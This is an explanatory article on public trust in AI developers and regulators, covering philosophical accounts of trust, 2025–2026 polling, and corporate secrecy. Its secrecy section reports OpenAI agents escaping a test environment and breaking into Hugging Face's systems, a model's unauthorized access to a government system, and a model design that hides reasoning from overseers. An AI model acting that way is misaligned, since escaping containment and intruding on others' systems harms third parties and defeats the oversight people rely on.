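# Public trust in AI developers, corporate and state secrecy, and the legitimacy of AI oversight

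## What it means to trust an AI developer or a regulator

Public trust in AI developers is the willingness of ordinary people to depend on the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, above all to judge whether their products are safe. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Hardly anyone outside the developers can examine a frontier model before its release, so the public depends on what the developers and, increasingly, government agencies report about it. The same questions of trust therefore apply to the agencies.

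### Who builds the models and who tests them

The developer tests its own model first and knows the most about it. Its staff can see the training data, the model's parameters, the tests that went badly and the models the company has never released. Outsiders get a selection of this information, usually in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model.

Two American agencies also examine models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing unit in the Department of Commerce, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up classified benchmarking of frontier models and a voluntary review in which an outside body examines a model before its release. Classification legally restricts information to people with official clearance, so cleared officials can see test results that citizens,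 journalists and academic specialists cannot.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models, some before release, and publishes part of what it finds. Private evaluators such as the non-profit METR get access by agreement with the developer, and the agreement may limit their time, the version they see and what they may publish. The public has only the released product and whatever these organisations choose to disclose.

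### Trust to do what?

Pollsters often ask people whether they trust politicians, teachers or technology companies. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in the talk *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), pointed out that the sensible reply is to ask, "To do what?" She might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

On this view, a person (A) trusts someone (B) to do a particular thing (X), and changing any of the three can change whether the trust holds. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which did much to bring the subject into modern moral philosophy, describes the relation slightly differently, as A trusting B with some valued thing C, which emphasizes what A stands to lose.

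A person can consistently trust an AI company to supply a useful product while distrusting it to decide whether its next model is safe to release. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day to draft letters has good grounds for trusting the company to supply a tool that writes decent ones. She reads each draft before sending it, she loses ten minutes if it is bad, and the company loses a customer if the drafts get worse. These grounds don't extend to the release decision. She cannot inspect the new model, a mistake could harm people who never bought anything from the company, and the company earns money by releasing it.

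Heavy use of a product is poor evidence that people trust its maker's judgement about danger. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) explains that conduct is good evidence of trust only when people have a choice. People who seriously mistrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, so what they drink is some evidence of whether they trust it. Nobody can opt out of a public harm, so conduct there is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, patients who have never used a chatbot suffer along with those who use one daily. O'Neill was also wary of polls, because people can declare mistrust without giving anything up. Even trust in AI in general, which is much vaguer than trust in a developer's judgement, does not simply follow use. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) found that 48.4%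 of Danes and only 17.8% of Romanians had recently used generative AI, but Romanians trusted AI as much or slightly more.

Trust in a company also differs from trust in its software. According to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, philosophers commonly hold that people can rely on a program as they rely on a chair, but cannot strictly trust it, because it has no goodwill to depend on. Ordinary people nonetheless talk and behave as though they can. The dispute matters in practice because praising a machine as "trustworthy" may draw attention away from the responsibilities of the people who made it. This difficulty largely disappears with a company or an agency, because the people who run it have motives and duties and can be held to account.

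### Reliance, trust and distrust

In Baier's best-known example, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, and customers who have nowhere else to go keep buying there. They still rely on the shop, though they no longer trust it. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. Trusting the shopkeeper would also mean counting on his goodwill towards them. Betrayal is possible only where there was trust. Kant's neighbours set their day by his regular habits, and if he had overslept, they would have had reason to be disappointed but not to feel let down.

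By this standard, much of what is called trust in AI companies is reliance. A customer who expects a developer to behave well because a scandal would hurt its revenue is relying on its fear of scandal and its desire for profit. That can be decent protection, but it lasts only as long as the motive does. Baier noted this limit in her own example of the shopkeeper, who wants his customers unharmed at least as long as this does not get in the way of his profits. A developer that could beat a rival to market by cutting a month of testing is in the same position.

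Trusting someone also means giving them some discretion. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has failed as a babysitter, even if he meant well, because he took on more than the parents had entrusted to him. A critic of AI developers can make the same complaint without accusing anyone of malice. Customers who trusted the companies to make a useful product did not obviously trust them to decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone.

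Some theorists make goodwill less central. The political scientist Russell Hardin, in a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) reproduced by the research project InterPARES Trust, based trust on encapsulated interest. I trust you because you value our continuing relationship, which gives you your own reason to take my interests into account. On this account, the right kind of self-interest is a ground for trust. This fits a paying subscriber rather well but fits a bystander badly, because the bystander has no relationship with the developer to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats competence and willingness to do the thing in question as clearly part of trustworthiness, but treats the role of motive as an open controversy. For companies and agencies, a definition close to Baier's is more useful because the public so often worries about their motives. Trust is a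 person's willingness to depend on someone for a particular matter, expecting competence, honesty and goodwill, while reliance is dependence without the expectation of goodwill.

Distrust is more than a lack of trust. Hardin and many philosophers treat the two as contraries, meaning that a person cannot both trust and distrust the same party in the same matter but can do neither. Someone who has never heard of CAISI has no expectations of it, whereas someone who distrusts it expects it to fail or exploit them. The philosopher Paul Faulkner objected in 2017 that this neutral ground exists only for trust in particular tasks. He argued that when a person loses a general, background trust in someone, they are left with distrust. This matters for government agencies because many citizens have never formed a view about a safety regulator and simply assume that it does its job. If they learned of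 a cover-up, they would probably come to distrust the regulator rather than become neutral about it.

Survey respondents who do not give a favourable answer about AI are not necessarily sceptical of it. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 35% gave an unfavourable answer, but another 12% had not heard of AI and 5% did not know. Counting these last two groups as sceptics would misdescribe about a sixth of the sample.

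### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In 1995, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published the most widely used model of how people judge whether someone is trustworthy. As Lucau and colleagues summarise it, trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and it depends on how people perceive that party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Frontier developers can clearly build powerful models, but finding out whether a model would help an amateur attack a power grid takes a different skill, and a company that excels at building models may be mediocre at this. An executive who answers a question about safety testing by listing the model's achievements is giving evidence of the company's skill at building models, not at testing their safety.

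Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond the wish for profit. It becomes visible when the two conflict, for instance when a safeguard annoys paying customers and the company could quietly remove it. Outsiders seldom see such decisions, so benevolence is the hardest of the grounds for trust for them to judge.

Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, such as honesty and keeping promises. If a developer announces that it will run certain tests before every release, then skips them because a competitor is ahead, it has failed on integrity even if the model turns out to be harmless.

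A regulator must also show ability, benevolence and integrity, though it is likely to have different difficulties from a developer. Its ability depends on hiring people whom developers can pay far more. Its benevolence is in doubt if it seems to put the industry or the government of the day before the public. Its integrity depends on treating a politically favoured company like any other. Citizens also consider how a public body reaches its decisions and what results they have, according to the research on public institutions that Maggetti (2026) reviews in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

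People can judge a developer or regulator favourably on one of these grounds and unfavourably on another. Everett and colleagues similarly observe that one AI system may be highly capable but deceptive, and another ethically sound but unreliable. A single trust score does not show which ground for trust is missing, and the remedies have little in common. More and better testers would address doubts about a company's ability, but would not reassure a citizen who believes that the company would hide whatever the testers found.

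### Well-placed trust

The model of Mayer and his colleagues deals only with perceptions, which can be wrong. Trustworthiness means actually being competent, honest and well disposed in a given matter, whether or not anyone believes it. O'Neill insists that trustworthiness comes first. People have to judge it, and trust is their response to it. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff were ruined because they trusted him. Parents who refused the measles vaccine because they believed it more dangerous than the disease made the opposite mistake, an example O'Neill uses in her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* She adds that untrustworthy people must hide what they are, or their schemes fail at once. Polls of public trust therefore cannot show who deserves it.

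Maggetti sets out the possible combinations of trust and trustworthiness for AI systems, and they apply fairly easily to developers too. Trust in a trustworthy developer is warranted, and so is distrust of an untrustworthy one. People make a mistake when they trust a developer that does not deserve it, because they then overlook its faults, and also when they distrust one that does, because they give up the benefits of a sound product. Trust is calibrated when it is proportionate to trustworthiness. A campaign to raise trust in all developers reduces the second kind of error but increases the first.

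Much of the research on public attitudes looks for ways to raise trust. In *Worthy of Trust?*, a conference panel on AI in government, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) criticized studies that advise on which "levers" increase citizens' trust in a technology but pay little attention to whether it works. They call the likely result "manufactured trust", meaning more confidence than the system's quality justifies. They also warn that unconditional distrust can damage public administration, and they recommend some vigilance. In their 2026 article of the same title, according to Flanders and Nungsari, they argue for calibrated trust based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. Labels are an obvious way to manufacture trust. Everett and colleagues report a concern that developers could misuse a "trustworthy AI" badge much as polluters misuse green ones.

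One objection to calibrated trust is that it requires evidence most people will never have. A citizen cannot rerun a test for dangerous capabilities, especially a classified one. But a safety agency is of little use if everyone withholds trust until they have checked its work. If it urgently warned people to stop using a certain model, they would need to act before anyone outside the agency could verify the warning. On this view, institutions need a reserve of trust from people who cannot check their work.

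O'Neill concedes much of this. She argues that trust is necessary because guarantees are incomplete, and that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer because every auditor is another person somebody has to trust. But people can decide whom to trust without checking everything themselves or trusting blindly. In her auditing lecture, she notes that someone who knows nothing about computers can still buy one sensibly by looking at the brand and the guarantee. The guarantee is good evidence because the seller stands to lose if the computer fails. An AI developer might offer similar evidence by accepting liability for damage, or by letting outside testers publish bad results without its permission.

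*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a company's internal safety procedures are necessary but cannot give outsiders a reliable signal on their own, so independent certification should provide one. Certification helps only if the certifier is itself competent and honest, so it reduces the problem of trust but leaves some of it with the certifier. The objection is right that citizens must trust those who oversee AI beyond what they can verify. But it gives no reason to want citizens to trust a company or agency regardless of its conduct, since a dishonest one would benefit from that trust at least as much as an honest one.

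## How far people trust AI companies and governments

In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reported that 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

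Anthropic paid for this survey and chose its questions, which is a reason to treat the results with care. On this question, however, the result was unfavourable to Anthropic, as AI companies came last of all the institutions listed. The company's interest is easier to see in how it presented the results, which it published alongside its own proposals for mandatory independent testing of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI, has different interests but found a similar order. When it asked Americans who should determine the development of the most advanced AI, they put international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies.

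### What Americans doubt

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 59% of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February 2026 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

Americans trusted the people who run the companies even less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all. The pollsters reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, according to 최's Korean news report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"*. Warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news shortly before, which may have made people's answers more severe.

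Quinnipiac also asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 86% said yes while 9% said no. The question didn't specify who would write or enforce the standards, so the result doesn't show support for any particular body. People do seem to care who writes the rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, while only 9% thought they were mainly for the public's protection.

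This suspicion concerns the companies' goodwill more than their skill. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 May 2026, on why AI companies might be encouraging people to use AI. Of the reasons offered, large majorities chose giving the companies more power and replacing human workers, while smaller majorities chose advancing science and medicine and making everyday tasks simpler. Many people must therefore believe that the companies have both selfish and benign motives. They can rely on the products without trusting the makers. In the same survey, two-thirds of Americans thought that government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

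AI companies are not the only institutions with low public trust. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust, the share of respondents who trust a person or institution minus the share who do not. Net trust was positive only for respondents themselves, their families and their friends. Every institution on the list, including news organisations, scored below zero, and AI companies did not score lowest.

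British opinion looks similar on a related measure, favourability. About three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But a person can dislike a company's politics or its founder and still trust it to do careful work. YouGov came closer to measuring trust in November 2026, when it asked Americans how trustworthy, in general, they rate the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Because the question says "in general", each respondent had to decide what the leaders would be trusted to do.

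### Why one survey finds 15% and another 61%

Fathom, an organisation that wants third-party experts to have a meaningful say in AI oversight, ran a national poll in spring 2026. Its *AI Governance* reports that 61% of Americans trusted technology companies, whereas Anthropic had found a few months earlier that 15% trusted AI companies. Pew's figure for low confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and February 2026, so most of the difference must come from how Fathom and Anthropic asked the question and counted the answers.

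The Anthropic and Fathom surveys asked about different companies and different tasks. Anthropic asked about "AI companies" making decisions on how the technology develops. Fathom says it asked whom Americans trust to lead the AI transition and to govern AI, and its category was "tech companies", which includes firms whose phones and software people have used for twenty years without much harm. Respondents may also find it natural for such firms to lead a technical change while wanting someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable.

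The percentages suggest that Fathom and Anthropic used different answer formats. Fathom reports 71% for independent experts, 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. These add up to 220%, so the average respondent endorsed 2.2 of the four groups. Anthropic's five figures add up to 117%, so its average respondent endorsed about 1.2 of five. This would be expected if Fathom's respondents rated each group separately and Fathom counted mild trust as trust, while Anthropic's format required a firmer commitment. Fathom's announcement gives neither the exact question nor the answer options, and Anthropic's gives only a paraphrase, so this remains an inference. But the choice of what to count as trust can have an effect this large. In Quinnipiac's results, counting only "a lot" of trust gives 3%, while adding "some" gives 24%.

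"Don't know" answers explain less of the gap. Anthropic's total includes people who gave this answer or skipped the question, which lowers every percentage. Suppose 15 out of 100 people trust the companies, 55 do not and 30 don't know. Trust is then 15% among everyone, but 21% among the 70 with an opinion. Excluding people without an opinion would raise 15% to 61% only if they made up three-quarters of the sample.

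How polls count undecided people can badly distort other figures, however, especially those about individuals. Euronews (2026) reported a poll in which 81% distrusted Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, and around 75% distrusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. TechSpot, apparently covering the same poll of young people, put trust in Karp at 19%. The two figures for Karp add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for people who have never heard of him. Many young people surely haven't, so the 81% probably includes people who don't know who he is as well as people who distrust him.

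Sampling error cannot explain the gap between Anthropic's and Fathom's figures either. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, and even a poll of 1,000 people usually has a margin of about three points. A large sample can still be biased, since people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't. But Anthropic used an online panel too and got the lower figure.

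The American surveys look less contradictory with their questions side by side.

| Survey | Whom the question concerned | The matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI companies | Making decisions about AI's development and use | 15% trust them |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Leaders of AI companies | None specified | 24% have "a lot" of trust or "some" |
| Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) | Businesses | Using AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
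| Pew Research Center | US companies | Developing and using AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence |
| Fathom | Technology companies | Leading the transition and governing AI | 61% trust them |

Fathom's 61% is the outlier. It is decent evidence that most Americans would accept some role for technology companies and prefer them to elected officials, but poor evidence that most Americans trust AI developers to judge the safety of their own models. Anthropic's 15% shows that few people actively want AI companies to make the decisions, but some of the other 85% had no view, so they cannot all be counted as distrusting the companies.

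Respondents in both surveys trust independent experts most, but the surveys differ on whether companies or government rank higher. Anthropic found slightly more trust in the federal government than in AI companies, whereas Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies more than federal agencies, and Pew's were a little less doubtful of companies than of government. This may be partly because Pew asked whether companies would behave responsibly in their own work, while Anthropic asked about decisions that affect everyone. People can also interpret "government" differently. Fathom found a 14-point difference in trust between federal agencies and elected officials, so a respondent who hears "the federal government" and thinks of Congress will answer differently from one who thinks of food inspectors.

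The experts' lead also deserves some caution because respondents did not have to say which experts they meant, who would pay them or what would happen when the experts disagreed. Support also depends on what the experts would do. In a separate Gallup survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release. On who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% would let each company write its own (the answers overlap). In the poll Euronews reported, only 36% thought an independent expert body should set the rules. People appear readier to have experts examine AI than govern it, although the surveys differ too much to measure the gap.

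Small additions to a question can change the answer as much as listing different institutions can. Fathom found that 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, until its risks are better understood. But respondents split 49% to 41% when asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control of the country's own path. The prospect of giving up national control divided people. Mentioning a drawback does not by itself explain the change, because 86% still rated verification as important when Fathom added that it might slow innovation.

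### From the first surveys to 2026

Before ChatGPT was released, Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found no institution in which a majority of Americans had even "a fair amount" of confidence to manage AI. People trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations (the example given was OpenAI) more than governments. In a pilot survey in July 2017, respondents had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in the other organisations. Zhang and Dafoe also found that confidence in American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, was roughly the same as confidence in technology companies and non-profits.

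Low public trust in international bodies seems to have lasted. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares the American public's trust with that of AI researchers on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The public gave the United Nations an average of 1.06, close to "not too much", and the researchers gave it 1.74. In Anthropic's survey years later, respondents trusted international bodies no more than the federal government.

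The questions have changed since those surveys, so comparing them with present ones doesn't give a reliable trend. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research mainly from North America and Europe, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in that research. It describes trust in both technology companies and governments as often "low to middling". This evidence doesn't show that the public used to trust AI companies and has since lost faith in them.

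The best available survey series are short. Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 how far they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share answering "a lot" or "some" rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Trust fell more sharply that year among adults aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Trust among Republicans fell from 41% to 35%, but they remained the most trusting political group.

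Differences between the parties have changed more than overall opinion, most clearly in Pew's surveys of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence, counting people who lean towards each party. In February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67% because the two shifts largely cancelled out.

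AI policy may explain part of the reversal Pew found. A Democrat who wants strict regulation has reason to doubt an administration that favours letting companies regulate themselves. But the same reversal has occurred outside AI. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that between 2024 and 2026 the share with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Much of the shift in Pew's results therefore probably reflects who holds the presidency. If an AI-testing agency answered to the president, its reputation would probably swing in the same way after an election, even if its staff and methods stayed the same.

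In the United States, Republicans now trust AI and its makers more than Democrats do. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, found that 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 56% and 45% in late 2024. In Pew's 2026 survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were doubtful of AI companies. Two years earlier, the gap between the parties was one point.

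The partisan gap in reputation varies between AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only one point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. That same year, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Two companies are too few to show that a quarrel with the government protects a company's reputation, but they do show that opinion has not split along party lines for every developer.

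Majorities in both parties support a government role in AI, and support is still higher among Democrats. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in AI's development and regulation. Many people want the government to act but doubt that the current government will do it well.

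### Trust in governments around the world

In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 31% in the United States, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). It was 39% in Britain and 40% in Canada, and the average was 54%. The top four countries were all in Southeast Asia: Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%).

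Here too, the American figure depends on how the question is worded. In a Pew survey from spring 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. That is 13 points more trust than Ipsos found at about the same time, so small differences between countries in either survey mean little. But an ordinary change of wording is unlikely to eliminate the 50-point gap between the United States and Singapore.

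In several of the high-scoring countries, criticizing the government is riskier than in the United States. Respondents there may doubt that an online survey is anonymous and give the safe answer. Or they may answer sincerely but have heard little about official failures because the press is not free to report them. In either case, 81% trust in one country and 31% in another would not measure the same thing.

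Ipsos's figures do not fit well with the idea that fear and censorship explain most of the pattern, which would generally make trust higher where people are less free. Hungary scored 33% in 2025, after its government had spent years bringing much of the press under friendly ownership. Turkey, which has prosecuted many people for insulting the president, scored 48%. Chile (67%), India (65%) and Poland (61%) hold competitive elections and scored above the average. The ranking does not include China, which would be the most interesting test.

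This comparison does not rule out fear in any single country. Researchers can look for it with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone revealing their own answer to it. If that estimate is well below the share who agree when asked directly, fear is a likely reason.

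Other explanations do not depend on repression. Southeast Asians are among the most optimistic people in the world about AI, so some may have been expressing hope for the technology as much as a judgement of their officials. Many of Ipsos's questions ask whether people agree with a statement, and people in some cultures are more likely to agree with any statement. Stanford HAI also warns, about another international survey, that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. Finally, some governments may have earned more trust than others. Singapore, for example, has had a competent civil service for decades.

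Few people run any risk by criticizing a foreign government, so fear has little effect on survey answers about one. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, the median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A Chinese or American body would start at a disadvantage in persuading other countries to accept its safety findings, even if people at home trusted it.

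### Does using AI make people trust its makers?

Heavy users of AI view it and its makers more favourably than other people do. Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in private, 2,717 people in its sample, trusted every institution it asked about, including AI companies, more than the public did. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, found that heavy users were evenly split on whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative, at 29% each. Among non-users, 54% expected a negative impact and 9% a positive one.

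Heavy users still tend to support regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users. Anthropic found that 74% of its heaviest users wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of the public. Fathom, however, found that "super-users" were the group most willing to give up governance for speed. These findings are compatible because Fathom made people choose between governance and speed, while Anthropic asked about government involvement without mentioning a trade-off.

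Using AI products might build trust, as people find them helpful and don't experience the disasters they had read about. But people who already trust technology may also be the first to adopt it. Anthropic's heaviest users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Many of them probably had a favourable view before they started using the products.

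Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while overall confidence in AI stayed at 46%. If starting to use AI made a person 20 percentage points more likely to have confidence in it, that increase in use should have raised overall confidence by about four points (0.22 × 20 = 4.4). The Quinnipiac University Poll reported a similar pattern in March 2026, with use increasing while opinions of AI worsened. Bad news may have cancelled out the effect of experience, so these figures do not prove that use has no effect, but they make it unlikely that adoption alone will increase public confidence.

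Using a chatbot also teaches people little about how its developer behaves. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%. Daily users were about as likely as everyone else to be worried about AI (48% against 50%).

Better evidence could come from people who did not choose to use AI. In the Rutgers research, 31% of employed Americans said their job requires it. If these people became more trusting than similar workers who are not required to use AI, their earlier enthusiasm could not easily explain the difference. Surveys that interview the same people more than once would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart, and could compare those who started using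 AI in between with those who did not. So far it has published only the average changes for the whole group.

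## What AI companies keep secret and how the public reads it

Corporate secrecy means that a company withholds information about its models, tests, incidents or plans, whatever the reason. AI developers mostly do this to protect trade secrets, prevent misuse, limit their legal liability or avoid embarrassment. Anyone deciding whether to trust a developer needs to know the reason, because withholding a model's instructions for making nerve gas protects people, while hiding a failed safety test may endanger them.

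### Why developers withhold information

Training a frontier model involves thousands of decisions about data, hardware and design, and a rival that knew them could skip many expensive experiments. Developers therefore treat many of these decisions as trade secrets. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Such secrecy is now normal. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), developers rarely share their training code, and in 2025 they most often released notable models through interfaces that limit what users can do. Outside researchers can't repeat the training and have trouble testing a model under conditions its developer did not choose.

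On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. To prevent misuse, it gave access only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

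Anthropic withheld the model but published a great deal about it, including a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model it was not making commercially available. People without access could not check whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said, and Anthropic's warning was also an advertisement for the model's power. The partners, which included Amazon Web Services, got a head start on everyone else. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* compares the decision with OpenAI's refusal in 2019 to release the full version of GPT-2, a far weaker text generator. Many people criticized that refusal as overcautious.

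Two months later, according to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released a successor to the public as Claude Fable 5, which passes risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a different model. It restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without this rerouting. A company might do this because it was sincerely worried about misuse, or because it wanted to sell the model as soon as it decently could.

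Fear of lawsuits helps to explain why developers say so little about their training data. A company that lists the books and websites it used shows copyright holders whom to sue and for what. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes the growing secrecy to both competition and liability. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but by March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Even small teams seem able to do the work. The paper examined five published summaries, mostly from small open-source teams, and judged four of them adequate. Those teams, however, probably had less to fear from lawsuits.

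OpenAI's old exit agreements are the clearest case of secrecy to avoid embarrassment. From at least 2019 until 2024, the company required departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He told the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox about the terms, and OpenAI dropped them soon after she published the story. An ordinary confidentiality agreement can protect a trade secret, but a ban on criticism also covers opinions and facts that everyone already knows, so it mainly protects the company's reputation.

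Staff also faced less formal pressure. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what the company published about AI's risks. OpenAI also kept some power over people who leave, even after it dropped the agreements. The essayist Gwern wrote that, as of July 2025, the company could still forbid them to sell their shares.

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reports that a later company review found earlier misbehaviour, including a model's unauthorized access to an Australian government system in June. OpenAI then set up a framework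 for reporting such misbehaviour publicly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had missed the June incident or kept quiet about it.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for advantage

To outsiders, secrecy for safety looks the same as secrecy for competitive advantage. In either case, the company can say that publication would do harm, and the evidence needed to check that claim is usually in the material it withholds. Companies often have both motives. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out technical details.

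In autumn 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers fell out over information that was valuable for both reasons. A September news article had described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance while making its reasoning steps less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. The company came to suspect Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and dismissed them on 1 October.

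A rival would want to know about the Astra design because it makes a model better, and a safety researcher would because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to catch it planning something harmful. It is therefore accurate for OpenAI to call the information a trade secret and for its critics to call it a safety finding.

The three researchers denied breaking any rules. They wrote in an open letter that they had dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of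 trust'*, also referred to a serious breach of trust beyond the matters in the letter, but OpenAI did not say what the breach was.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026) that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he thought unsurprising given the company's record. They had little other evidence. But even if OpenAI had caught a real leaker, it would have found this hard to prove without publishing the leaked material, so its silence on the details is weak evidence against it.

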